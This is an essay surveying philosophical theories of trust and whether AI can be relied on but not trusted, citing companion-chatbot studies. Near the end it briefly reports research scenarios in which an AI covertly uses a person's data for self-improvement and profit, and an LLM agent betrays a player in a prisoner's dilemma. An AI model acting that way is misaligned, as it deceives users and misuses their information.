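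Jones also recognised that a person can be reliably benevolent towards us without our trusting him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* illustrates this with another sexist employer who, unlike the first, truly cares about the women on his staff. He avoids giving them hard tasks because he thinks the work would frustrate them, but they would welcome it. They may see that he means well and still not trust him. Some philosophers conclude that trust involves expecting shared values, norms or interests, though they don't usually require goodwill as well.

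Baier can reply differently, because she asks what the trustor has entrusted to the trustee. She imagines walking into lonely library stacks after judging the few people there to be harmless. One of them seizes her from behind, frightens her, and explains that it was for her own good, to teach her to be more careful. She would have been grateful if the same stranger had shoved her out of the way of falling books, even if the shove had hurt. Both acts may show goodwill, but she had trusted the stranger only with her peace and safety at that moment, not with her long-term safety. Likewise, the women in the office have entrusted their careers to the employer, but he is looking after their comfort. This answers the objection, but only by requiring more than kind feelings from the trustee, whose goodwill must concern what the trustor has entrusted.

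### When goodwill seems unnecessary

Onora O'Neill, among others, has argued that people can trust without presuming goodwill. The usual example is trust in strangers. A traveller who asks for directions has no reason to think that the passer-by cares about her in particular. A patient may also trust a surgeon who knows him and plainly dislikes him.

Baier was aware of such cases and says that the goodwill may be minimal. People who have laid down their arms and raised a white flag, she says, trust even their enemies not to fire, and British police and burglars used to trust each other not to carry deadly weapons. She accepts that "taking care of" what someone has entrusted must sometimes mean very little, so that a stranger may do it just by leaving the person alone. But even minimal goodwill probably doesn't explain the white flag. A soldier may hold his fire because of a code of honour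 while wishing every man opposite him dead, so even if his restraint counts as goodwill, it isn't goodwill towards the men who are trusting him.

On an alternative view, the traveller presumes only that the stranger is committed to common decency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to Carolyn McLeod, who takes the relevant motive to be moral integrity. This view explains trust in strangers better than the goodwill account does. Critics object that people often trust others without expecting them to have a moral motive.

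In *Trust and Distrust*, Katherine Hawley argues that distrust exposes problems for accounts on which the trustor attributes a certain motive to the trustee. If trust is reliance with an expectation of goodwill, then distrust should be a refusal to rely, with an expectation of ill will. But people also distrust those who are careless but wish nobody harm, and they can expect ill will from someone without distrusting them. Hawley imagines an honourable opponent who campaigns to have her imprisoned for crimes she didn't commit. She can't rely on the opponent for help and knows the opponent wishes her ill, but she need not distrust someone so honest and open.

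The careless person is the easier case. Baier's definition mentions a lack of goodwill as well as ill will, and Jones's includes competence, so someone could distrust him for caring too little or for being bad at the job. The honourable opponent is harder to accommodate. Jones holds that there is neutral ground between trust and distrust, but this doesn't help if expecting ill will is enough for distrust. A defender could say that ill will matters only if one expects it to affect how the person behaves in the matter at hand. Hawley can be confident that the opponent won't forge evidence, because forging it would go against the opponent's conscience. To say that she trusts the opponent on that point, the goodwill theorist would have to count conscience as a form of goodwill.

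### Narrow and broad goodwill

If "goodwill" is read narrowly, as friendly feeling or personal liking, the theory excludes both the soldier and the opponent, along with the surgeon who dislikes his patient and many other professionals whom people trust. Jones avoided this in 1996 by using the word broadly enough to include conscientiousness.

By 2012 she had come to think that the broad sense was no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her worry that it made goodwill a "meaningless catchall". Saying that someone has goodwill would mean only that they have some positive motive, which might not even be directed towards the trustor. Suppose that Kant kept to the timetable of his walk out of self-discipline, which is a decent motive. If any decent motive is goodwill, then neighbours who counted on his self-discipline were relying on his goodwill and so trusted him, even though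 Baier introduced goodwill to explain why they did not.

Jones rejected both senses and gave up the theory. Her later account focuses on whether trustees respond to the fact that someone is counting on them, and allows for various motives.

A defender of Baier might choose a sense in between and define goodwill as concern for what the trustor has entrusted. The surgeon can dislike his patient and still care whether the patient recovers. Kant had no such concern for his neighbours' schedules. Baier's discussion of parents supports this reading. A child who doesn't feel especially loved can still trust her parents with her health and success, because they care about these things, if only out of pride or a wish to perpetuate the family name. But if pride is enough, the theory comes close to Hardin's, in which the mechanic cares about the customer's brakes because he wants her to come back. The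 definition also still excludes the soldier with the code of honour, who has no concern for the lives his enemies have entrusted to him.

### What is left of the theory

The goodwill account is most convincing for close relationships and for tasks that leave the trustee a lot of discretion. Parents can't list everything a babysitter should do, so they need her to care how the child is. The account fails as a theory of all trust, because no single sense of "goodwill" covers both the babysitter and soldier cases while excluding the Kant case. In *The Conditions of Trust*, Pope (2024) argues that every theory of this type meets counterexamples, often suggested by a rival theory, and concludes that trust comes in many forms. On that view, reliance on goodwill can be one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers are still looking for a unified account.

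Baier's explanation of betrayal also has a rival. Kirton traces the personal importance of trust to people's need for secure attachments and for belonging to a group. This would explain why a husband's lie hurts more than a shop assistant's, without making goodwill part of trust. But a need for attachment, like an expectation of goodwill, is better at explaining why betrayal hurts than why it is wrong.

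Jones's second condition can be kept without requiring goodwill. It explains why people resent unwelcome trust, and it excludes Kant, who was not moved by his neighbours' dependence on him. It doesn't exclude Madoff. Cogley's version excludes him because his victim owes him nothing, and what people owe one another can also explain why a betrayal is a wrong. It is not obvious that they must owe one another goodwill. A drycleaner owes his customer a clean, untorn shirt, and she can hold him to that whether or not he cares about her.

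## Trust as holding someone to a commitment

Normative accounts of trust start from expectations like the one the customer has of her drycleaner. On these accounts, people trust someone when they rely on him to do something and also expect it *of* him, so that they have grounds for complaint if he doesn't. This could fill the gap in Baier's betrayal test, which doesn't explain when it is fitting to feel betrayed. But people can expect things of each other that they have no right to expect, so a normative account also has to explain what makes an expectation fair.

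### The participant stance

In 1994 Richard Holton proposed that trust is reliance from what he called the participant stance. He took the idea from P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which is about how people respond to others' attitudes towards them. If a man treads on a woman's hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she will normally resent him only for the contempt. Strawson called responses such as resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes, and they go along with praising and blaming people for what they do. Someone who is open to such feelings about a person treats him as responsible for his actions. One can also step back and treat him as something to predict or manage, much like a machine.

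For Holton, the participant stance involved in trust includes a readiness to feel betrayed. The confidence trickster lacks this readiness because he uses his victim's kindness as an instrument. Kant's neighbours also lacked it. They no doubt considered him a responsible person, but they weren't ready to feel betrayed if he missed his walk.

Hawley (2016) argues in *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice* that if we withhold the stance from someone who deserves it, we fail to treat them as a mature adult. She would do this if a friend promised to meet her for coffee and she merely estimated the chance that the friend would turn up. Hawley thinks this failure is why it is so diminishing to hear "I'm not angry, I'm just disappointed".

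She also argues that the stance isn't enough for trust. In her example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, her partner comes to rely on her to make him dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible person throughout, but he may know that she doesn't want dinner to become a matter of trust between them. If so, he needn't feel betrayed if she doesn't cook.

Holton could answer that, on his account too, a partner who isn't ready to feel betrayed about dinner doesn't trust Hawley to make it. This saves the definition, but it doesn't explain why the partner would be wrong to feel betrayed. If he did feel betrayed because there was no dinner, he would seem to meet Holton's conditions in full, and Hawley could still say that she never owed him a meal. Karen Jones and Philip Nickel similarly complain that Holton doesn't say what would justify feeling betrayed. Jones points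 out that the trustee may have failed by accident.

### Normative expectations

Margaret Urban Walker developed Holton's idea in 2006 by stressing that people who take the participant stance hold one another responsible. They expect others to act as they should, not just as they probably will. On her account, a trustworthy person is someone who acts as they should, and almost any motive will do. Her examples of motives include goodwill, pride in one's role, an impersonal sense of obligation and "fear of penalties for poor performance".

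This account fits cases that are difficult for the goodwill account. A surgeon who dislikes his patient can be trustworthy out of professional pride, and a soldier who wishes his enemies dead can be trustworthy out of duty. Fear is a harder case for it. Baier denied that a husband trusts his wife if he thinks only fear keeps her dutiful. Walker can agree if the husband merely predicts that his wife will obey. But if he also thinks she owes him obedience, he has a normative expectation of her, and on this account he seems to trust her while relying on her fear. Walker could still criticise the marriage, but on grounds other than a lack of trust.

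Her account also does not resolve the case of the sulking partner, because he expects Hawley to provide dinner and thinks that she should. Hawley asks of such theories what must be true outside the trustor's head for this kind of expectation to be appropriate.

### Counting on someone as a reason

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit hold a trust-responsive theory, on which a person who trusts someone expects the mere fact of this reliance to "weigh on" the trusted person as a reason to do what they are being relied on to do. Jones adopted a theory of this type in 2012, after giving up her goodwill account. On this account, a trustworthy person is competent and would find the fact that someone was counting on them to do something a compelling reason to do it.

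A reason in this sense differs from a motive. A woman might collect a friend from the airport because she loves him, and a colleague might do it because she is conscientious. For both, the fact that he is waiting for a lift can be a compelling reason to go. Jones therefore allows many motives, including love, duty and goodwill. She rules out ill will and indifference, since people with those motives are unlikely to treat someone's dependence as a reason to help. A mechanic who does honest work only because he fears the inspectors could meet Walker's conditions, but he wouldn't meet Jones's if he didn't care whether his customers were counting on him.

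Faulkner asks for a little more, describing a trustworthy act as one that a person does at least partly in response to someone's dependence. In the trust game, a trustworthy trustee reasons from the fact that the investor has made herself vulnerable. If he reasons instead from the praise he would get for returning the money, he is reasoning in the wrong way, even if he returns it. This counts against Pettit's earlier argument, which relied on the trustee's wish to be thought well of.

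Responding well to someone's dependence can also mean refusing what they ask for. Faulkner imagines a thirsty traveller who asks for water from the well in front of a house. The owner says no and goes inside to fetch clean water from a tank at the back, because animals fell into the well and poisoned it. The traveller thinks the owner is untrustworthy, but the owner is doing what a trustworthy person would do.

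Baier's passenger who falls asleep among strangers is a problem for trust-responsive theories too. McGeer and Pettit require the trustor to make the reliance clear, which excludes the sleeping passenger. Jones's 2012 condition is about what a person *would* do, so someone can be trustworthy before anyone counts on her, but she still can't respond to dependence she hasn't noticed. In *Trust and Testimony*, Nickel (2012) denies that trust requires this kind of responsiveness. Some philosophers use it to explain why a person who believes a lie told to him may rebuke the liar, while an eavesdropper who believes the same lie may not. Nickel argues that such differences, where they are genuine, have a better explanation.

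A more basic problem is that depending on someone doesn't by itself create a claim on them. Kirton's *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security* describes John, who is too busy finishing an essay to buy dinner, so he plans to secretly take some of the food that his flatmate Elis is about to put in the shared fridge. John is merely relying on Elis. Suppose instead that John tells Elis his plan. A kind flatmate might treat John's reliance as a reason to go shopping, but if Elis ate out instead, he wouldn't have betrayed John. Trust-responsive theorists can reply that this reason is weak and often outweighed, but "betrayal" would be the wrong word even if Elis had nothing better to do.

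Kirton contrasts John with Maria, who has the same deadline. Her flatmate Izzy has told her not to worry and promised to buy her food. If Izzy doesn't bother, Maria has a complaint that John lacks, although both are equally hungry.

### Hawley's commitment account

On Hawley's 2014 theory, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it.

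Neither trust nor distrust is appropriate without a commitment. Hawley therefore separates the question of whether something is a matter of trust or distrust at all from the question of which one the person deserves, and people can get either wrong. Her neighbour never offered to write her book chapter, so Hawley neither trusts nor distrusts her to do it. If the neighbour offers to look after the garden, one of the two attitudes is appropriate, though Hawley may not know which. A neighbour who always breaks her promise to turn the music off at midnight deserves distrust.

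Kant had no commitment to walk past at eight, and Elis had none to buy John's dinner. The trickster's victim may *think* she is committed to handing over her money, but *Trust and Distrust* reports that Hawley denies this commitment is genuine. The trickster knows it isn't, so he doesn't trust her.

Hawley uses "commitment" very broadly. Commitments can be implicit or explicit, trivial or weighty, welcome or unwelcome, and people can have them because of their roles as well as their promises. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (Festenstein 2020) applies the idea to politics, where people attribute commitments to others based on their social and political roles. Everyday habits can also develop into commitments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Hawley's example of a woman who regularly brings too much lunch to work, and a colleague who gets used to eating her leftovers.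 If one day she eats everything herself, she owes him no apology. But if they enjoy eating together, she tells him what she will bring tomorrow, and he says how much he is looking forward to it, she may then have a commitment, even though she never promised anything.

The commitment need not be to the person doing the trusting. In another of Hawley's cases, a girl's friend promises her a lift home from a party, and the girl's parent relies on this promise and drinks several glasses of wine. The parent trusts the friend, who may not know that the parent is counting on her.

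Hawley says that to be trustworthy in some respect, it is enough to act in line with one's commitment, "regardless of motive". The friend who promised to drive the girl home meets this condition even if she does it only because she wants company, and not because of her promise. Likewise, the trustor only has to believe that the trustee has the commitment and will do what it requires.

The sexist employer who daydreams about his staff is a hard case for this claim. He keeps his commitments about pay and promotions, so Hawley has to call him trustworthy about both, even if the women would disagree. She could reply that his motive is evidence that he may stop treating them fairly if he loses interest in them, but a defender of the calculative account could say the same. Anyone who thinks the women's trust was misplaced even if he would never stop will find Hawley's condition too weak.

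Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, lists questions that divide theories of trustworthiness, including whether the trustee must act from direct concern for the trustor and whether the motive must come from realising that someone trusts her. The normative accounts give different answers:

| Account | Condition on the trustee | Motives it rules out | Must the trustee know of the trust? | Must the trustee be open to blame? |
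|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holton | The trustor relies on it as someone responsible for its actions | None in particular | No | The trustor must treat it as if it is |
| Walker | It acts as it should | None in particular | No | The trustor must hold it responsible |
| Jones (2012), McGeer and Pettit | It finds the trustor's reliance a compelling reason to act | Ill will and indifference | Yes, in order to respond | Not a separate condition, but it must be able to weigh reasons |
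| Faulkner | It acts well, partly in response to the trustor's dependence | Any that leave the trustor's dependence out | Yes, at least of the dependence | Not a separate condition, but it ought to respond well |
| Hawley | It has a commitment and acts in line with it | None | No | The definition doesn't mention blame |

Someone can be open to blame without deserving it every time she lets a person down. Jones points out that two people may count on someone to do incompatible things, so that she has to be untrustworthy to one of them, though she may have done nothing wrong overall. Hawley's position on blame is less clear than Holton's or Walker's. Her definition requires only a commitment, but she treats resentment as a natural response to broken commitments and describes distrust as a moral criticism. If only someone open to blame can have a commitment, her account is as demanding as theirs,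 and a machine would have to be open to blame to meet its conditions.

### Problems with distrust

Several counterexamples concern the role of reliance in Hawley's definitions. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, Tallant (2017) imagines that Ethel is going on holiday and her friend Alice promises to water her plants. Another friend, Alistair, then makes the same offer. He has been having a hard time, and Ethel thinks the job would get him out of the house, so she turns Alice down. Ethel recognises Alice's promise but doesn't rely on it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts Alice, which is plainly false.

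Hawley could say that Alice's commitment lapsed when Ethel turned her down, so the definition of distrust doesn't apply. But then the definition of trust doesn't apply either, even though Ethel could truthfully answer "Of course I do" if Alice asked "Don't you trust me?" Tallant repairs both definitions by requiring, for distrust, that people decline to rely on someone *because* they doubt that they can, and, for trust, only that they believe they could rely on the person if they needed to. Kelsall, whose commitment account doesn't require reliance, also argues that a reliance-based theory can't explain how people come to trust someone again after a betrayal.

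In *Trust and Distrust*, Jason D'Cruz describes a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. The financier believes that the borrowers have a commitment to repay but doesn't rely on them to do so. D'Cruz doubts that this is distrust, since the borrowers' unreliability is an opportunity for the financier. He suggests that distrust may be a defensive response to a threat. Tallant's repair doesn't help here, because the financier's reason for not relying on the borrowers is that he expects them to default.

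However, the financier may not trust the borrowers any more than a wary lender would. If someone asked him to lend them his own money, he would refuse, and he could naturally explain that he didn't trust them to pay it back. As things stand, he has nothing to lose if they default. If distrust requires vulnerability, as trust does, Hawley can add that condition and keep the link to commitment.

In his 2018 thesis, Kirton argues that distrust is wariness, not a kind of non-reliance. People can be wary of someone they are relying on, like Baier's townspeople who have to buy food from a shop they no longer trust. This is a better objection to Hawley's definition than the financier case, which depends on a disputed judgement. Hawley could answer it by defining distrust as doubt that someone will meet a commitment, whether or not one has to rely on them.

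D'Cruz also considers doubts about competence. A newly qualified lawyer offers to represent his uncle in a difficult case. His uncle doesn't doubt his commitment but declines because he is too inexperienced. Whether this is distrust seems to depend on whether the nephew should have known his limits. Hawley can explain why, because she holds that trustworthy people don't take on commitments they don't fulfil. A nephew who promises more than he can deliver fails on this count, even if he is sincere.

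### Feeling betrayed without a commitment

Kirton takes his main counterexample from Judith Herman's book *Trauma and Recovery*. After his ship sank, a navy veteran spent about twelve hours in the sea before a destroyer arrived. It picked up the officers first, although they were relatively safe in lifeboats. The veteran and the other men clinging to his raft had to wait another six or seven hours, and some of the enlisted men drowned. He knew that the rescuers were following naval procedure, but he still felt that his own side had betrayed him, and this upset him more than the enemy attack had. Kirton concludes that the veteran trusted his rescuers to do something contrary to their commitments.

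One reply is that the navy also had an implicit commitment to save the veteran. Kirton calls this ad hoc and says the explicit procedure would have cancelled any such commitment. But a rule about whom to rescue first doesn't set how long everyone else may be left in the water, and it hardly releases a navy from its duty to save its sailors. The veteran could have accepted the rule and still thought the navy had broken a commitment to him.

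This reply does not apply to Kirton's other example, in which two people begin a casual sexual relationship and agree that neither has to be faithful. One of them later feels betrayed on finding out that the other has been seeing someone else. The agreement does seem to cancel any implicit commitment. Hawley can say that the feeling is understandable but not fitting, and Kirton accepts that nobody has committed a blameworthy betrayal. He thinks that a theory of trust should explain why people are able to feel betrayed, whether or not they are right to, and he explains it by the need for secure attachment. The betrayal test is about when the feeling is fitting, which the commitment account explains better.

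The case still threatens Hawley's definition. If the hurt partner really trusted the other to be faithful, then people can trust someone without believing that person has a commitment. Hawley would have to say that the hurt partner only hoped for fidelity, or had come to believe that the agreement no longer applied. That is probably true of some couples, but it would be surprising if it were true of all.

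Kirton also argues that commitments depend on the possibility of betrayal. Suppose a man promises to bring a colleague a CD of his own music, wrongly thinking that she wants to hear it. Kirton says the promise doesn't bind him because she isn't vulnerable to his breaking it. If he is right, commitment can't be the basic explanation of betrayal. But the example may show only that a promise doesn't bind if the other person doesn't want what was promised. She could want the CD very much and still not feel betrayed if he forgot it.

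### Implicit and unwelcome commitments

Hawley's broad use of "commitment" helps her account cover ordinary trust, but it also makes the account harder to apply. The partner in the dinner case has no right to feel betrayed because the cook has no commitment to make dinner, and it seems to matter that the cook doesn't want one. Yet Hawley also says that commitments can be unwelcome, so not wanting one can't always be enough to avoid it. A father who wishes he didn't have to feed his children is still committed to feeding them, presumably because being a parent brings that commitment with it. But the husband in Baier's old-fashioned marriage might say that being a wife brings a commitment to cook dinner. To reject his claim, Hawley needs to say which roles really bind the people in them, and what society expects would be a bad test.

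Commitment doesn't cover everything a person ought to do, so it isn't too broad in the way "goodwill" can be when taken in its broad sense. Hawley gives the example of a Wild West town with an uneasy truce, surrounded by desert where, as everyone knows, people kill one another freely. Two armed strangers meet in the desert. If one shoots the other, he does a serious wrong and shows many vices, but untrustworthiness isn't one of them, because nobody there has made even an implicit commitment to respect life.

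The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different worry. If someone's commitment is implicit or unwelcome, knowing about it may not help to predict what they will do, so the account may be of little help in judging whether it is reasonable to trust them. Hawley's two questions address much of this worry. A commitment makes something a matter of trust or distrust, but deciding between them requires evidence about the person. If they don't welcome the commitment, that may be a good reason to distrust them.

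### Trust as ascribing an obligation

In 2007 Nickel proposed a closely related view, that trusting someone to do something means ascribing to them an obligation to do it. This explains why people are inclined to blame those they trusted who let them down. It also applies to the sulking partner, who trusts Hawley because he ascribes to her an obligation, but has no good reason to feel betrayed because she doesn't have that obligation.

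Critics object that such theories moralise trust by requiring trustworthy people to have a moral motive. The objection is only partly fair to Nickel's basic idea, since ascribing an obligation to someone doesn't mean expecting the obligation to motivate them. A lender can believe that a borrower is obliged to repay a loan but expect him to repay it out of fear of the courts.

Another difficulty is that obligation and trust don't always occur together. In the desert, each stranger has a moral obligation not to murder the other. One of them might ascribe that obligation to the other and decide to walk past because he looks peaceful. If Hawley is right that this isn't trust, then trust requires more than relying on someone believed to have an obligation. Trust can also exist without a moral obligation. A gangster may trust an accomplice not to talk to the police about a murder, while knowing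 that the accomplice morally ought to talk. Nickel could say that the gangster ascribes an obligation under the gang's code, not under morality. That is plausible, but such an obligation looks very much like one of Hawley's commitments.

### One extra factor or several

An infant who trusts its mother can't believe that she has a commitment or an obligation to feed it, because it has no concept of either. Faulkner concludes that the basic form of trust is trusting a person, and that trusting them to do a particular thing depends on it. Hawley reverses the order, treating trust in a person in general as relying on them to fulfil whatever commitments they may have. Her account fits trust in a business partner well enough, but it doesn't cover the infant's trust in its mother.

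Pluralists respond to such cases by denying that a single extra factor turns every kind of reliance into trust. Thomas Simpson argued in 2012 that "we must recognise plural forms of trust", and others, including Carolyn McLeod, have since taken a similar view. On this view, an infant's confidence in its mother could be one form of trust, and holding a drycleaner to his commitment could be another.

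A pluralist risks turning any counterexample into a new form of trust. If reliance on goodwill and reliance on a commitment both count, someone might ask why reliance on Kant's punctuality doesn't. In a thesis about trust in business, Clark (2024) offers a principle that could set a limit. He describes trustworthiness as whatever features of an agent reduce the vulnerabilities people face as limited, social beings, in specific ways that the agent brings about herself. Different vulnerabilities call for different features, so his view is "radically pluralist". Whether it excludes Kant depends on which ways of reducing a vulnerability count, since his regular walks kept his neighbours from losing track of the time. Clark's account of trustworthiness in response to reliance is narrower. It requires a person to respond to an obligation that arises when she offers her own reliability as a reason,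 and Kant never made his neighbours such an offer.

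## The argument that AI can be relied on but not trusted

In its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the European Commission's expert group applied the word "trustworthy" to the technology itself, the people and organisations behind it, and the wider social and technical systems around it. The group accepted that people don't usually call machines trustworthy, but wanted to use the word for AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, publicly called this "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023, *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*). The Commission drew on the guidelines for its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so if Metzinger is right, European regulation of AI started from a confused idea.

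### Ryan's argument

Ryan allows that people may trust the companies that make AI, but he lists five components of trust to show why they can't trust the AI itself. AI meets the first three. A passenger in a self-driving car can be confident that it will get her home, can believe it is competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it fails. Ryan treats competence mostly as an engineering problem that engineers may solve in time, as they did for chess.

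The other two components are the possibility of betrayal and the trustee's motive. A computer that won't start or a dog that tears up the couch can disappoint its owner, but Ryan denies that either can betray anyone, and he thinks the same is true of AI. Nor does AI act from goodwill or from a commitment to the person relying on it. His argument is strongest if set out like this:

1. Trusting someone, unlike relying on them, leaves one open to betrayal and involves a view of why they will do what one is counting on them to do.
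2. The rational account includes neither of these, so it describes only reliance.
3. Real trust must therefore fit the affective account or the normative account.
4. On the affective account, the trustee must be emotionally moved by the fact that someone is counting on it.
5. AI has no feelings, so nothing can move it in this way.
6. On the normative account, the trustee must act from a commitment to the trustor and be open to blame if it fails.
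7. AI can do neither.
8. People can therefore rely on AI, but any trust they place in it is misplaced.

Ryan states the first step more loosely, saying that trust must contain "many" of the five components and that each comes in degrees. On that wording, three of the five might be enough, so the argument works only if betrayal and motive are both necessary.

He supports the second premise with O'Neill's point that trust need not match a person's track record. Competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but they needn't agree about whether to trust him. People also make peace treaties with enemies who have broken earlier ones.

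### Medical AI and the category mistake

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) makes a similar argument about medicine. He thinks that if AI systems come to outperform doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have a duty to defer to them. Patients will then depend on a machine's output instead of a doctor's judgement.

Hatherley contrasts a patient's trust in the GP who has treated him for 15 years with a burglar's reliance on a homeowner's regular hours. In his view, a patient who depends on an AI system merely relies on it, as the burglar does, because the system has no motives and can't take on the obligations that a patient's trust creates for a doctor. If it misses a disease and the patient dies, people will blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. He says that trusting AI would be like trusting the sun to rise. That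 comparison goes too far, because people build AI systems to do a job and, unlike the sun, these systems can do it badly.

Critics like Metzinger hold that an AI system is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, so they are not putting it in the same category as a swindler, who is untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues compare calling an AI system either one to ascribing colours to numbers. In Hawley's terms, what the system does is not a matter of trust or distrust.

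Calling trust in AI a "category mistake" claims more than the premises support. A category mistake attributes a property to something that could not have it, such as a colour to a number, but premises 5 and 7 describe only what AI systems happen to lack. Zanotti and colleagues accept that a future system with intentions, consciousness and free will would arguably be trustworthy or untrustworthy, though they regard such systems as conjecture. Metzinger's claim that "only humans" can be trusted is stronger still, since it would rule out trusting a firm.

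### Emotion, motive and blame

Premise 4 requires more of the trustee than Jones did. Ryan quotes her condition that the trustee be "favourably moved" by being counted on, and concludes that the trustee must have an emotion. But someone can be moved by a fact by treating it as a reason to act. Jones also accepted conscientiousness as goodwill, and conscientiousness need not involve any particular emotion.

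Ryan has a better argument for requiring feeling, based on work by the philosopher Eddy Nahmias and colleagues. If a being can't consciously feel anything, it is hard to see how anything could matter to it, and a being to which nothing matters can't care about anyone. Even a bookkeeper who feels little for her clients presumably minds whether their accounts are right. Ryan's argument may be correct, but it is a theory of caring, which someone could reject while accepting Jones's account of trust.

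Premise 6 combines a condition about motive with one about blame. Ryan's condition on motive is stricter than that of Walker, who accepts almost any motive, or Hawley, who requires no particular one. Walker and Holton support Ryan's view on blame, but the premise applies to Hawley's account only if having a commitment requires being open to blame.

Ryan's case for premise 7 is partly practical. He worries that after a crash, the maker of a self-driving car could escape responsibility by pointing to the car's autonomy, and he quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who makes a similar point. This is a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible, but it doesn't show that only the manufacturer is responsible, since a hospital can be responsible for a surgeon's mistake without the surgeon being any less to blame.

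Premise 2 is right about Gambetta but wrong about Hardin, who says the trustor must believe the trustee takes her interests into account "because they are mine". Premise 3 should therefore include his theory.

Hardin is not much help to a defender of trust in AI, though. Hatherley quotes him as saying he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests. Unlike Hardin's honest mechanic, who wants to keep his customer, such a machine has nothing to gain from keeping its user. The company that sells it does gain from keeping subscribers, so a subscriber could trust the company in Hardin's sense. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust does allow medical AI to be trustworthy. Gambetta's account plainly would, but Ryan could answer that it describes reliance rather than trust.

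Ryan also limited his argument to narrow AI, partly because he thought general AI was still speculative. The argument is convincing for narrow AI. A program that flags suspicious insurance claims has no goodwill, makes no promises and can't answer for its mistakes, so calling it "trustworthy" adds little to calling it "accurate". Language-model agents are harder to dismiss, because they take on unfamiliar tasks in many fields and write that they will complete them. Ryan also describes AI's emotional responses as pre-defined and programmed, but nobody writes a language model's replies in advance. Premises 5 and 7 therefore need a new defence, since Ryan argued for them with simpler systems in mind, though none of this shows that a language model has feelings or deserves blame.

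### Losing a companion

In Ryan's account, the fourth component of trust is that the trustor "may feel betrayed". Some AI systems might meet this condition if it is taken literally. Users of companion chatbots, which are designed for long-term friendship or romance, can become very upset when a company changes or withdraws the chatbot.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the chatbot Replika to stop processing Italians' data. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had gone along with it now replied "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 3,072 Reddit posts from the month before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning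 mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 (0.13% to 0.65% of the total), and posts mentioning refunds from 3 to 321. People who post on such forums are probably more attached to their companions than most users are, and the most upset may have posted most.

An experiment by the same team avoids part of this problem. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Users who read that their companion had turned cold and was rejecting them averaged 51 out of 100 on a measure of mourning, compared with 8 for those who read that nothing had changed. The average for a cold companion fell to 39 when users read that the company let them go back to the old version.

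De Freitas and colleagues also separated mourning from disappointment, which Ryan thinks is the fitting response to a failure of AI. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing their Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more than anything else on the list except a pet. Disappointment alone therefore doesn't describe their reaction. Mourning isn't betrayal either, since people mourn friends who never wronged them, and the researchers didn't measure betrayal.

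Other evidence suggests that people often direct their anger at the company. In *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) asked 58 users of the companion app Soulmate open-ended questions around the time its developer shut it down. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and most coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform. Users often prepared for the shutdown with their companion, which suggests that they didn't think the companion was letting them down. A few were simply disappointed, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works.

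OpenAI caused a similar reaction in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. It restored GPT-4o after protests, then retired it in February 2026. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts by 381 X accounts during nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Users grieved for GPT-4o but felt betrayed by the people who had removed it, and one told OpenAI's chief executive, "This feels cruel, Sam".

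Many of the complaints were also about what OpenAI owed its users. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% made claims about rights or fair procedure, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from a longer period and also found specific demands about how the company should manage and retire its models. These expectations are normative, but they are directed at a company. Lai warns that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or outrage.

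Withdrawing a model is a poor test of whether people feel betrayed by AI, because the model hasn't let anyone down. If a hospital dismisses a patient's favourite nurse, the patient may feel betrayed by the hospital but hardly by the nurse. The Replika update is a better test, since the companion itself seemed to reject its user. *AI Gossip* (2025) describes Replika users as feeling betrayed by both the companion and the company.

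Two studies asked people about bad behaviour by the AI itself. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. 83.3% said they condemned betrayal by a language-model agent more than betrayal by a program that followed fixed rules, partly because the agent's betrayal seemed more deliberate. This comparison is between two kinds of machine, so it doesn't show whether they would have condemned a person more. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) used a scenario in which an AI reveals, after many years, that it has been using a person's information to improve itself and increase profit. Fifteen participants, or 54%, had mixed feelings, while six thought this was bad and six thought it was good. None of them described it as a matter of loyalty, and five suggested that the user should have known better.

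### Feeling betrayed and being betrayed

Ryan's claim has to be that feeling betrayed by a chatbot is unfitting, so it wouldn't be refuted even if every user felt betrayed.

On the commitment account, it can be fitting to feel betrayed by a company. Replika's makers advertised a companion who was "always here to listen and talk" and charged for role-play, so subscribers had some grounds for complaint when the role-play stopped. A regulator's order may excuse a company for making a change without necessarily excusing how it does so. Sixth Tone reports that when new Chinese rules on emotional dependence took effect in July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features immediately. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to another app, so Qwen's users seem to have the stronger complaint.

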